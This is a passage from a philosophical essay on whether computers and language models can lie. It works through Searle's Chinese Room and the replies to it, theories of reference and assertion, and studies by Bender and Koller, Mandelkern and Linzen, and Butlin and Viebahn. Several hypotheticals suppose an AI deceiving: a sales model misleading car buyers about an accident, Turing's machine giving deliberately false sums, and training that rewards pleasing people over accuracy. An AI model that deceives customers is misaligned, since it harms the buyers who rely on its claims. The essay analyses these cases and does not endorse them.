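Castro's own case against lying computers rests on self-knowledge, not understanding, but Castro reports that Morris reached the opposite conclusion. Morris tried to show that a computer can assert, believe and want. He argued that a printed sentence can count as a computer's assertion if a reader can interpret it as one in a meaningful context. He thought a computer could "want" something if a programmer built a bias into it, as a sort of recorded volition. Belief was more awkward, because he held that a computer strictly follows its program and so always believes what it asserts. But he thought it could still misrepresent the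 relationship between what it "intends" to do and what it announces.

Castro calls it naive to treat a programmed bias as a desire, and thinks a reader's interpretation is too weak a basis for saying that a computer has asserted something. Searle's argument suggests a more specific objection. A woman's will records what she wanted to happen to her house, but the paper it is written on doesn't want anything. If a program records a programmer's wishes in the same way, and its sentences mean something only because people read them, then the elements of a lie that Morris identifies belong to the people around the computer.

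### Whose lie is it?

Searle thought computers seem to have intentionality only because the people who program and use them do. Some of his first critics pointed out that the symbols in his Chinese room are perfectly good Chinese, whether or not the man knows it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle answered by distinguishing derived intentionality from the original kind, which he called "intrinsic". The symbols are about things because Chinese speakers use them that way, but their use doesn't give the man or the program any thoughts about those things.

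Derived intentionality is enough to make the slip false. It means that nobody is in the room, and somebody is. But a lie also needs someone who doesn't believe it, and the person who wrote the rules may be that someone. Suppose Hua added the new rule so that visitors would think the room was empty. She is then lying to them, even if she is asleep when the man passes out the slip. A householder does much the same when he has no dog but hangs a "Beware of the dog" sign on his gate. (Whether a machine can itself assert something on Hua's behalf is a separate question.)

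Sometimes there is no such person. Hua might have forgotten to remove a rule meant for days when the room really was empty, like the dealer who forgot about Program A. Or the denial might result from hundreds of rules she wrote for other purposes, in a combination she never foresaw. In either case, nobody would have lied, even though the slip would be just as false.

Even the falsehood depends on how people interpret the symbols. In the article that MIT excerpts, Searle imagines treating the Chinese symbols as chess moves while a woman at the window reads them as stock market predictions. If the slip stands for a knight's move, it isn't true or false, so it can't be a lie. Searle says the number of possible interpretations is unlimited. That may be so, but very few would turn a sensible conversation in Chinese into a sensible game of chess. A critic might think this affects what the symbols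 mean. Searle would reply that someone outside the program still has to use them for conversation or for chess.

Thirty years before Searle's article, Alan Turing described a machine that gives false answers. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), he proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing considered the objection that the machine would give itself away by being too good at arithmetic, and replied that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes to confuse the interrogator. In his sample conversation, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer, given after a pause of about thirty seconds, is 105,621, but the correct sum is 105,721.

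Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", which happen when a machine breaks down, from "errors of conclusion", which happen when it types something false. He noted that the second kind is possible only if the machine's output has a meaning. Searle could agree and add that people supply the meaning. In his view, a computer that answers "4" to "2 plus 2" has no idea that "4" means four. So even if Turing's machine first works out 105,721 and then changes a digit, it has only stored one numeral and printed another, without taking either to be the right answer.

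The machine's designer does know the difference between right and wrong answers, but she has probably never seen this sum. She knows only that some of the answers the machine prints will be false. She is in a similar position to the man who passes out a slip on the programmer's word that it is false. If he can lie about something without knowing what it is, she can presumably lie about sums she has never done. One might still hesitate to call her a liar, because the interrogator has agreed to a game in which he expects such tricks, just as poker players expect bluffs and don't usually call them lies.

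### Simulated storms and simulated proofs

Searle suspected that people believe in strong AI because they confuse simulating something with duplicating it. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to drench them, or a simulation of a fire to burn down the neighbourhood. In the 1990 article, Searle adds that a program simulating a stomach can't digest a pizza. He sees no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

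A common reply is that some simulations are the real thing. If a program simulates a mathematician writing a proof, and every step follows from the ones before it, the result is a proof. Chess is harder to classify. Turing wrote a chess program that a person could carry out with pencil and paper without knowing the rules of chess or even that it was a game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether a computer running such a program plays chess or only simulates playing it. Its moves are certainly legal, and when it wins, the opponent's position on the board really is lost.

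A computer's description of a storm is not a storm, because it contains no wind or water. A proof, however, consists of steps in the right order, so anything with those steps is a proof, even if a computer produced it. Whether a simulated lie is more like the storm or the proof depends on what makes something a lie.

Unlike a simulated storm, a simulated lie can have the same effects as a real one. A buyer who believes Program B's denial may hand over real money. But these effects don't make the denial a lie. Sophie lied about her homework even if Nicole didn't believe her, and an honest mistake can cost a buyer just as much as a lie.

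A computer that simulates a lie can produce a sentence that is actually false, just as one that simulates a proof can produce an actual proof. A proof remains a proof whatever its author believed, but whether a false sentence is a lie depends on what was going on in the speaker's mind. "This car has had no accidents" is a lie from a dealer who knows about the crash and an honest mistake from one whose mechanic hid it from him. Similarly, a perfect copy of your signature isn't your signature unless you made it or authorised someone to make it for you.

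So whether a simulated lie is a lie depends on whether simulated disbelief is disbelief. Functionalists think belief and disbelief are matters of organisation, like the steps of a proof, so for them a program that reproduced everything relevant in a liar's mind would be lying. Searle thinks they are biological products, like digestion, so even a perfect simulation wouldn't contain them. The examples of the storm and the proof can't settle this, because people choose between them according to what they already think about belief. But both sides should agree that copying only a liar's words isn't enough, since an honest speaker could have used the same words.

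### A clerk runs Program B

Nothing inside Program A depends on whether a car has crashed, so functionalists, like Searle, have no reason to say that it disbelieves its denial, and any lie would be the dealer's.

Program B is a better test of Searle's argument, because what it prints depends on the record. Suppose the dealer's computer breaks down, and he asks Ivo, a clerk who reads no English, to run Program B by hand. The dealer tells him in Bulgarian to look through each car's record for the shape "crash" and, if he finds it, to give the buyer card 7, which has "This car has had no accidents" printed on it. Ivo spots the shape reliably, so his denials depend on the record exactly as the computer's did. He still isn't lying, because he doesn't know that the record is about accidents or that the card denies one, though the dealer is lying to the buyers through him.

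Like Ivo, the computer isn't lying, since it matches the same shapes and knows less about cars than he does. Someone could insist that the whole system of Ivo, the record and the cards disbelieves the denial, but this is hard to take seriously when the system has only one rule. Even functionalists usually think a belief must combine with many other states, and the connection between a shape and a card doesn't combine with anything. This objection to calling the whole system a liar would be weaker for a much larger program, though Searle would say the size made no difference.

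If Program B doesn't lie, there may be no liar among the people responsible for it either. Suppose a programmer wrote B as a deliberately bad example for a training course, with a warning at the top of the code. A colleague deleted the warning by mistake and sent the program to the dealer. The programmer wasn't talking to any buyers, the colleague didn't know what the program did, and the dealer believed its reports were accurate. So nobody lied to the buyer, even though the program had the crash on record and printed that there hadn't been one.

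## Can symbol manipulation give rise to meaning?

Ivo had one rule and one card, but a program that could chat in Chinese would need an enormous number of rules. Many of Searle's critics think running those rules would create understanding somewhere, even if the man following them had none. Others agree with Searle about the room but think a different machine, such as a robot or a simulated brain, would understand. If any of these critics is right, a machine might know what its false statements mean.

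### The whole room

According to the *systems reply*, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is part of a larger system that does. The system also includes the rule book, his scratch paper and the boxes of symbols.

Searle answers by having the man memorise the rules and do all the working in his head, so that he no longer needs the room. The whole system is now inside him, and he still has no idea which symbols mean "hamburger", so Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand Chinese either. Someone might object that the man now contains two subsystems, one for each language. Searle replies that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He adds that if an input, an output and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too.

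The stomach is a problem for anyone who credits every information processor with a mind, but defenders of the systems reply can also require abilities that a stomach lacks, such as discussing hamburgers. The answer about memorising assumes that if a person can't do something, no part of him can. Jack Copeland thinks this is false, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. When a cricketer catches a ball, parts of his brain may be solving equations that he couldn't solve himself.

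This only shows that the system *might* understand. Shaffer objects that people who say it does understand are begging the question, because they argue that its operations match those of a Chinese speaker, and Searle denies that this is enough. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* treats the Chinese Room as a challenge instead of a refutation. We can't infer anything about the system from the man's ignorance, but somebody should explain how the system can understand Chinese when the man, who carries out every operation, doesn't.

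*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) objects that both sides argue about who understands without defining understanding. It also points out that a fluent room must be able to answer questions like "What is four times thirty-seven?" for any numbers a visitor chooses. No finite list of answers could cover them all, so the rule book must contain a method for multiplying. That makes the room more than a huge phrase book. But a pocket calculator also has a method for multiplying, and few people think it understands arithmetic.

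Suppose the system understands Chinese and passes out the slip that says nobody is in the room. The man still isn't lying. The system may not be lying either, because the man's knowledge that he is in there has no effect on the Chinese answers. For all the system can tell, the room may be empty. To lie, it would need a belief of its own that contradicted the slip. If the system told another visitor in Chinese, "There's a man in here, but I'm not supposed to mention him," that would be some evidence of such a belief. So if the systems reply is right, the system could lie even though the man doesn't, but a false slip isn't necessarily a lie.

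### A mind that the program creates

The *virtual-mind reply* is that a running program may create a mind that is neither the man nor the whole system, much as a games console can create a character. The philosopher David Cole suggests asking the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers would have nothing to do with Searle's height or breakfast. Cole also considers a program that answers in both Chinese and Korean, has different memories in each language, and denies in Chinese that it knows any Korean. One mind can't both know Korean and not know it, so Cole argues that if anything understands the questions, there must be two minds, and neither can be the system that runs them both.

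Searle's answer about subsystems applies here too, since he would say that a "virtual" Chinese speaker has only the same meaningless symbols. The physicist Roger Penrose also finds it implausible that a person could create an understanding outside his own consciousness by carrying out a procedure. Tim Maudlin, however, thinks Searle never adequately answered this reply.

The reply is right that "nothing understands" doesn't follow from "the man doesn't understand". But Cole's argument establishes only whose understanding it would be if there were any. Different languages and memories don't show that there is any, since a novelist can give them to two characters and nobody thinks she has created two people.

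A language model can answer one person as an honest mechanic and the next as a crooked dealer. If each character were a virtual mind, one could be honest and the other a liar, even though they ran on the same computer. But the dealer might be more like Iago, who lies to Othello in Shakespeare's play while the actor playing him lies to nobody. Unlike Othello, a buyer cheated by the dealer is a real person who loses real money. Her loss is a good reason to blame somebody, but it isn't evidence that the dealer has a mind.

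### A robot

People know what hamburgers are partly because they have seen and eaten them. Defenders of the *robot reply* therefore suggest putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that it can connect its symbols with the things they stand for.

Searle's first answer to the robot reply is that it gives up strong AI, because it admits that a program isn't enough for meaning without causal connections to the world. He is right, but the argument that a program cannot lie doesn't show that a computer with cameras and wheels cannot. People who care about what actual machines can do may be happy to give up strong AI.

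Searle's second answer is to imagine himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and is still only manipulating symbols. Jerry Fodor objected that Searle had shown only that one kind of connection between symbols and the world fails, the kind that runs through a little man with a rule book.

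The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if the giant robot smashes much of Tokyo while Searle obliviously follows his rules, Searle isn't guilty of the destruction. By the same reasoning, if the robot then tells the police that it spent the day in Osaka, and anyone is lying, it's the robot, not Searle.

Searle's resistance to the robot reply makes more sense given what he means by content. *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* (Chalmers, 1992) distinguishes externalist and internalist conceptions of content. On an externalist view, a state is about hamburgers partly because of its causal connections with hamburgers. Searle is an internalist. He thinks that if he were a brain in a vat, he could have the same mental states as now, though most of them would be false. If content has to come from inside a system, a camera can't supply it. The robot reply is therefore much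 more persuasive to externalists, and many philosophers of language were becoming externalists around the time Searle published his argument.

### A simulated brain

Defenders of the *brain-simulator reply* instead imagine a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. They argue that if the speaker understands Chinese, the program must too.

Searle replaces the man's symbols with water pipes. Each pipe connection corresponds to a synapse, and the man follows rules for opening valves until Chinese answers come out. Searle thinks it is obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argues that the simulation copies the pattern of neuron firings but not the brain's power to cause thoughts.

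Other philosophers have changed the example so that the brain gradually becomes a machine. In the encyclopedia's version, a disease destroys Otto's neurons one at a time. Surgeons replace each with an artificial neuron that Searle controls by radio from his room, following a program, and Otto behaves just as he did before. Suppose Otto smokes in secret and tells his wife he has quit. With one artificial neuron, he is surely lying. Once all his neurons are artificial, he still smokes in secret and tells her the same thing. Searle's view seems to imply that at some point Otto stopped lying because he stopped meaning anything, and that nobody, including Otto, could have noticed the change.

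In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers uses cases like this to argue that mental states depend on a system's causal organisation, the pattern of how its parts affect one another. He calls a property an *organisational invariant* if it survives every change that preserves this pattern. Chalmers thinks belief is an organisational invariant because it is defined by its causal role. Digestion is not, since a stomach whose parts were replaced with metal would eventually stop breaking down food, even if the pattern were preserved. He also imagines a single demon gradually taking over the work of all the neurons, until the result is much like the Chinese Room. On his view, the system as a whole still has its thoughts, but the demon doesn't share them, and neither does the man in the room.

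Searle can say that belief is like digestion, and that something can vanish gradually without anyone being able to say when. The comparison with digestion favours Chalmers, at least for beliefs, because people can check whether a metal stomach digests food, but nothing Otto says, does or remembers would reveal that his beliefs had gone.

Otto's case suggests that a program that copied a liar's brain closely enough could lie, but it doesn't settle much about existing software. Language models don't copy anybody's brain, so their defenders need some other reason to think the models understand what they write.

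### Is it obvious that syntax isn't enough?

The robot reply can accept Searle's premise that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics, because it adds causal connections with the world. The other three replies challenge the premise, since they imply that running the right program could be enough. Searle calls the premise a "simple logical truth", but Shaffer objects that simply asserting it begs the question, since defenders of strong AI deny it. The story about the room doesn't prove the premise either. Getting from the man's ignorance to the general conclusion requires the further assumption that if the man lacks the mental states of a Chinese speaker, then syntax is never sufficient for them.

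Shaffer thinks this further premise is false. He imagines a world much like ours, except that its laws of nature make meaning emerge from sufficiently rich systems of syntax, the way liquidity emerges from large numbers of molecules. The man in that world could shuffle symbols without understanding them because his system wasn't rich enough, but richer systems would produce understanding. Nothing about this world seems contradictory, so the premise isn't a logical truth.

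Searle could reply that syntax isn't sufficient *by itself* even in Shaffer's world, because meaning there also depends on the special laws. That would save the premise, but the premise would then hardly count against computers understanding language. Every actual computer also obeys laws of nature, and nobody thinks a program could understand Chinese without them.

Chalmers makes the related objection that Searle confuses programs with the physical systems that run them. A program is a formal object, like a recipe, but a computer running it is a physical system in which voltages affect one another. He parodies Searle by arguing that recipes are syntactic and syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, so nobody can make a crumbly cake by following a recipe.

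Searle wrote in 1980 that a program's formal properties have no causal powers except to produce the next step when the machine is running. On his view, any other powers belong to the particular hardware, and the same program could run on water pipes that lack them. Chalmers thinks the hardware doesn't matter but the pattern of causes does, and the pipes would have that pattern too.

Searle later argued that whether something is computing depends entirely on how an observer interprets it. He claimed that some pattern of moving molecules in a wall matches the structure of the word processor WordStar. Chalmers and others reply that running a program requires more than passing through a matching series of states. The system must also be one that would have entered different states if it had received different inputs. If a typist presses a different key, WordStar shows a different letter, but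 nothing similar is true of the wall.

These objections undermine Searle's claim that his premise is obvious, but they don't show that any computer understands anything. Being a causal system isn't enough for understanding, since a toaster is one too, and Chalmers accepts that how a running program gets its content is still a substantial question.

### Where could meaning come from?

Some philosophers hold *functional-role* theories, on which an inner state gets its meaning from its connections with other states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a computer whose state represents kiwis because of its links to states for "bird" and "flightless". Rapaport defends a similar view, which he calls "syntactic semantics". A computer's states can have complicated connections to one another, but the worry is that they may never connect with anything else. *Agentic Large Language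 Models* (2026) recounts Stevan Harnad's comparison of such a system to somebody trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more Chinese.

Fred Dretske began with information instead. Smoke carries the information that there is a fire, because under normal conditions there wouldn't be smoke without one. A computer with a sensor can have states that carry information in this way, but so can a thermometer. Information of this kind also can't be false. Smoke from a stage machine carries no information about a fire, rather than false information. Beliefs can be false, so Dretske added that a state represents something only if it has the *function* of carrying information about it.

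Dretske thought natural selection and learning could give a state a function in its own right, whereas a fuel gauge has its function because engineers gave it one. He agreed with Searle that people add by using adding machines, but that the machines don't really add. On his theory, even a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person, produced by lightning striking a swamp, would have no beliefs at first because it would have no history, so it wouldn't be lying if it said it had never been near a swamp.

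Ruth Millikan also relies on function, but in her theory a signal's meaning depends mainly on how other parts of a system, or other animals, use it. Beavers slap the water with their tails when they sense danger, and other beavers take cover. Even if most slaps are false alarms, a slap means danger because taking cover helped the beavers' ancestors only when there was danger. A theory like this could also explain why a male firefly's inner state means "mate" and not "mate or predator", since approaching a flash helped his ancestors only when there was a mate.

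A computer could satisfy any of these theories, though not every computer does. Program B has almost no functional roles, and its programmer gave it whatever functions it has. A network that learns is a better candidate on Dretske's and Millikan's theories, because its states can acquire functions through its own history. Searle would reject all three theories as accounts of original intentionality because none of them requires consciousness. He thinks states that are about things in their own right must be at least potentially conscious.

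### The octopus

Language models seem to be a clear case of symbol manipulation, since they learn from text and produce text. But they are neural networks, which Chalmers pointed out in 1992 differ from the programs Searle first attacked. A traditional program operates on symbols such as ELEPHANT, and those same symbols supposedly represent elephants. A neural network operates on individual units that represent nothing on their own, and only patterns across many units can represent anything. So even if the operations are purely formal, the representations need not be the things that the rules operate on. To argue against such networks, Searle imagined a gymnasium full of English speakers who each do a small part of the work. He thought it obvious that neither the individuals nor the crowd would understand Chinese, so the dispute is again over the systems reply.

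The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller started the current debate about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place.

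The octopus does well with small talk. Then the remaining islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would have no useful answer, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language. They argue that a system can't learn this relation from expressions alone, though other data, such as pictures, might help.

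Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. They were trained on what many people wrote about bears, whereas the octopus had only two islanders' messages. So an inability to cope with emergencies is no longer good evidence that language models don't understand. Bender and Koller could still say that an octopus that had read more would write good advice without knowing what a bear is. But their story would then be much less persuasive, because the octopus's failure made its ignorance vivid.

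Evidence also suggests that learning to predict symbols can produce more than a list of which symbols follow which. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. They could still read the positions of the discs from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to match. The network had built something with the structure of a board. This doesn't establish that the structure is *about* Othello boards, since the same structure could describe a pattern of lights.

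### Meaning without reference

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning even if their words refer to nothing. They favour a functional-role theory, in which a concept's meaning consists in its relations to other concepts. People understand "unicorn" and "perpetual motion machine", although neither exists, because they know how these ideas relate to others. If this theory is right, one has to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other to determine whether it captures meaning. The fact that it learned from text isn't enough to rule that out.

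In *Large Language Models Understanding*, Nissani (2025) argues the opposite, that an inherent ambiguity prevents language models from tying words to definite concepts. To see why one might worry about this, suppose somebody swapped "left" and "right" throughout a library. The words would still be opposites, and most sentences using them would still be consistent with each other. A reader with a body could discover the swap by raising a hand, but someone who had only the library could not tell that anything was wrong, even if they noticed that most people were now "left-handed".

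Relations among words still narrow down their meanings a good deal, and human readers rely on these relations whenever they learn about things they have never seen. But "This car has had no accidents" can be false only because it is about a particular car, and relations among general ideas don't determine which car that is. Someone who lies to a buyer about the car needs words that refer to it.

### Borrowed reference

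Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a language model's words may refer even if it has never perceived anything. They draw on the externalist idea that people can borrow reference from each other. Many people know Peano only as the mathematician who discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, though Richard Dedekind discovered them first. When these people say "Peano", they still refer to Peano, not Dedekind, because they got the name through a chain of speakers that leads back to Peano. The text a language model learns from has the same kind of history. If an ant happened to trace "Peano" in the sand, the marks would have no such history.

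*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that borrowing requires an intention. According to Saul Kripke, who helped found externalism, a speaker must intend to use a name as others use it. If language models have no intentions, they can't borrow anything. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that Putnam set a similar condition, and that it is controversial whether language models could meet it.

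Even if reference requires no intention, it matters whether the words or the model does the referring. When a photocopier copies a letter about Peano, the name on the copy refers to Peano, but the photocopier doesn't refer to anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen make a good case that a model's words are more like the letter than the ant's trail. Anyone who thinks the model itself refers to Peano has to explain how it differs from the photocopier.

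In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a language model's internal states can refer to things in the world if they have suitable causal connections with the world and the function of tracking it. The title refers to the vectors, or lists of numbers, that language models use to represent words. Training on human preferences can supply the tracking function. If raters reward answers for being correct, internal states that help the model get the facts right become established *because* they match the facts, whereas a photocopier's states have no such history. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough, in limited domains. Their account fits well with Dretske's and Millikan's theories. However, it depends on what the raters reward. If they reward whatever sounds right to them, a model's states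 may come to track raters' opinions instead of the facts.

### Pictures and tools

Many language models now take images as well as text, and some can search databases, run programs or control other software. This looks like progress to anyone who thinks a model's problem is that it has only text. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) cites Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, who argue that language models lack understanding because their outputs are not grounded in experience of the world. A model that can compare the sentence "The door is dented" with a photograph of the door has at least one connection to the world that the octopus lacked.

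Searle's answer to the robot reply still applies, because a photograph reaches the model as numbers, just as the camera's signals reached him as symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière also deny, for a different reason, that images or a body are necessary or sufficient for reference. A system could learn which captions usually go with which arrays of pixels without any of its states having the function of tracking the objects in the pictures. On their view, images help only if they lead to states with the right functions.

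Tools, unlike photographs, can give a model feedback when it is wrong. Suppose a model orders a door for a 2019 car and the supplier's system replies that the part doesn't fit. The model looks up the registration, which dates the car to 2017, and orders another door. Its state for the car's age now affects whether the order succeeds. If developers train the model on many such tasks and reward success, its states can acquire the function of tracking cars. If they merely connect a finished model to the supplier, the model gets new information but its states don't yet have a new function, at least on theories that require a history of learning.

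*Agentic Large Language Models* describes the field as "deeply divided" on whether language models understand what they read and write.

### Referring is not understanding

People often refer to things they barely understand. Putnam admitted he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he referred to elms, because other speakers could tell the difference. A witness who signs a statement in a language he can't read may be signing something about a stolen bicycle without knowing it. In both cases the words refer because of how other people use them. Understanding depends on what the speaker can do with the words, such as drawing conclusions from them, applying them to new cases and noticing when they are wrong.

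If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a language model's sentences can be true or false, but it doesn't follow that the model understands them or is trying to tell anyone anything. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* points out that being able to refer doesn't entail intending to assert or deceive.

Language models have many of the abilities that usually go with understanding, but philosophers disagree about how much these abilities prove. *Asymmetric Communication* describes two views that draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who connected words' meanings to their use in shared activities, or "language games". Mallory argues that models can use language coherently without having human-like understanding. O'Connor thinks behaviour alone can't settle whether models are fellow players in these games. If understanding comes in degrees, a model might partially understand some things and still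 fall well short of a person. Searle insisted that a computer's understanding was zero, but the objections to his premise make that claim hard to defend as a matter of logic.

### What "crash" means to Program C

Replacing "crash" with "xqz" made no difference to Program B. Program C, the language model, would probably have trouble with a record that said "xqz", because it has learned thousands of connections between "crash" and other words. It could probably also recognise a crash in a record that never used the word, such as "left the road and hit an oak, front end rebuilt", where B would find nothing.

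Searle could point out that if we had replaced "crash" with "xqz" in everything C ever learned from, C would have treated "xqz" in just the same way. The same is true of a child who grew up among people who said "xqz" for crashes. This shows only that the shape of the word doesn't matter, and C's connections among words, records and cars could still help give it meaning.

On a functional-role theory, C probably has a fair grasp of what a crash is, since it can work out that a crash may bend the frame and lower the price. On Mandelkern and Linzen's view, its word "crash" refers to crashes because ours does. A causal chain also connects this collision to C, through the mechanic who wrote the record. On Dretske's and Millikan's theories, more depends on C's training. If developers rewarded it for reading documents accurately, some of its states may have the function of tracking what happened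 to the things the documents describe. If they rewarded it only for pleasing customers, its states may track what customers like to hear.

The sceptic's premise is that manipulating symbols by their form is not enough to grasp what they mean. That may still be true of a bare program, but it is a much weaker reason to deny that C grasps anything about the crash, since C is a running system that has been trained and has a record of this car. But even if C grasps what "This car has had no accidents" means, it might write the sentence without taking it to be false, just as a buyer can understand the sentence and believe it.

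## Can a machine assert anything?

A person can understand a sentence, know that it is false and say it aloud without lying. Suppose a car dealer knows that a car has been in a crash. He tests a loudspeaker by reading out the nearest piece of paper, which says "This car has had no accidents." He hasn't lied to the people walking past. Williams and Bayne (2024) give a similar example in *Chatting with Bots*, in which somebody says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone.

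These cases lack an assertion. Sorensen and others define a lie as an insincere assertion, so by their definitions a system that can't assert can't lie, whatever it understands or believes. Program C's denial would be false in the same way as the dealer's words into the loudspeaker.

### Three theories of assertion

Suppose a buyer asks the dealer about the car, and he answers in the same words. Philosophers disagree about what he has done this time that he didn't do with the loudspeaker.

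On Searle's theory, someone who asserts something expresses a belief. The speaker needn't hold that belief, but presumably must be the kind of thing that has beliefs. Williams and Bayne quote Bernard Williams, who wrote in 1973 that machines make assertions only in an "impoverished sense", because asserting involves deciding whether to say what one believes.

On Robert Stalnaker's theory, the dealer has proposed adding a claim to the common ground. If the buyer doesn't object, either of them can go on to talk about how cheap the insurance will be without discussing accidents again. A language model can do something similar, since it receives the earlier conversation as input and usually gives replies that fit it. But if common ground is what people believe and take each other to believe, tracking it requires theory of mind.

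On Robert Brandom's theory, the dealer has made a commitment. The buyer can ask how he knows, and she can complain if he turns out to be wrong. The commitment depends less on what he is thinking than on how other people are entitled to treat him. A machine might still be unable to make one because, as Schlangen (2025) points out, breaking a commitment must be able to have consequences. These range from slightly annoying someone to losing one's status or freedom, and it isn't obvious that a computer has any status or freedom to lose.

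### Functions and sanctions

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that language models don't assert anything. They hold that an asserter must produce outputs with a *descriptive function*, and that the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it.

An output has a descriptive function if its purpose is to be true or informative. If developers have trained a model only to predict text, the function of its outputs is to be statistically probable. When such a model continues a conspiracy theorist's blog post with more conspiracy theory, it is working properly. Butlin and Viebahn think further training for correctness or "groundedness" may give a model's outputs a descriptive function.

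Under this requirement, training that rewards misleading people could, oddly, make a program unable to lie. If a company trains Program C only to complete sales, and misleading buyers helps, C's replies may not have the function of being true, and so could not be lies. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that C's replies about cars usually have to be accurate for buyers to trust any of them, so they have a descriptive function that the denial fails to fulfil. A swindler's lies also depend on people generally telling the truth.

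According to Williams and Bayne, Butlin and Viebahn think that sanctioning a speaker involves three things: people keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of how often a chatbot is right. Some chatbots may also be sensitive to people's assessments, because developers use human ratings to adjust what the chatbots write. But Butlin and Viebahn argue that losing credibility isn't bad for chatbots, because chatbots have no interests.

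An imaginary thermometer illustrates the difference. It has a button for reporting wrong readings, and after enough presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its credibility, and it responds, but it still doesn't seem to be asserting that the room is at 20 degrees. Pressing the button doesn't punish it, either.

### What would count as sanctioning a machine?

A customer who catches a chatbot in a falsehood can give it a bad rating or stop using it, and the company can retrain it or switch it off. A human sales assistant might face a bad review, a training course or dismissal. These are sanctions for her because she wants to keep her job and her good name, but when customers stop using a chatbot, the obvious loser is the company.

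Suppose the dealer gives Program C $5,000 for advertising and lets any buyer it misinforms claim $500 of that money. He trains C under this arrangement for months, and it begins to check each car's record before answering, because claims leave it less to spend on selling cars. Buyers can now interfere with what C is trying to achieve, if C is trying to achieve anything.

Butlin and Viebahn suggest that having interests probably requires being conscious, or caring about some property of oneself or one's surroundings. A functionalist might say that C cares about its budget because it acts to protect it. A sceptic will say that C is only a more elaborate thermometer. Whether C meets the requirement of sanctions therefore depends on what is going on inside the machine, and not only on how others can treat it.

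Asserters also may not all have to care about losing credibility. A dying man who no longer cares what anyone thinks of him can still lie to his nurse. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that he is at least the kind of being that people can sanction. Toddlers are a harder case because they tell people things even though, as Williams and Bayne point out, losing credibility isn't bad for them in any robust sense.

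### Does asserting require theory of mind?

Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, starts from a more demanding definition, based on work by P. F. Strawson and Paul Grice. Someone asserts that it is raining by uttering a sentence with that meaning, intending the hearer to believe it partly by recognising this very intention. Anyone who intends this must be able to think about beliefs and intentions. Tiehen leaves open whether language models have intentions, but he argues that they can't have intentions about other minds:

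1. Nothing can learn what causes what from statistical patterns alone.
2. Language models learn from statistical patterns alone.
3. So language models don't understand causes.
4. Theory of mind is a theory about what causes mental states and what they cause.
5. So language models lack theory of mind.

He concludes that they can't assert, and probably can't perform other speech acts such as requesting or promising.

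Tiehen takes the first step from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and illustrates it with church records from Murcia, in Spain, for the years 1600 to 1836. The probability of rain on a given day was 71 per cent higher if the local church had prayed for rain in the previous month. That doesn't show that prayer brought the rain. The economists who studied the records think that droughts made people pray and also tended to end in rain. Pearl writes P(rain | prayer) for the probability of rain when somebody observes prayers, and P(rain | *do*(prayer)) for its probability when somebody intervenes to make the prayers happen. If the economists are right, then

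P(rain | prayer) > P(rain), but P(rain | *do*(prayer)) = P(rain).

The correlation alone fits both explanations. Pearl thinks that a learner can choose between them only if it starts with some assumptions about causes, and that standard language models start with none.

The argument's second step is open to doubt. A language model's training text includes people's explanations of what causes what and reports of experiments in which somebody intervened, so it contains more than a table of prayers and rainfall does. Tiehen could reply that the model only learns which words go with "causes". But many developers also train their models by trial and error, where what happens next depends on the model's output. This is much closer to intervening than to reading old records. Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's claim is controversial and mostly takes it for granted to see what follows.

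Language models also do well on tests of theory of mind. Tiehen reports that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, matched six-year-olds on stories about false beliefs. In another study, it correctly answered 93 per cent of questions about sixth-order mental states, such as what I know you believe I want you to imagine I hope you think, compared with 82 per cent for human adults. Tiehen admits that these results would refute his argument if taken at face value.

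He replies that a model could get the right answers by learning how mental *words* occur together. In the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is as easy to see as "crying", whereas a child watching Joanna cry has to infer the pain. He adds that a system with theory of mind would use it constantly to lie, threaten and plead, and he found little sign of this.

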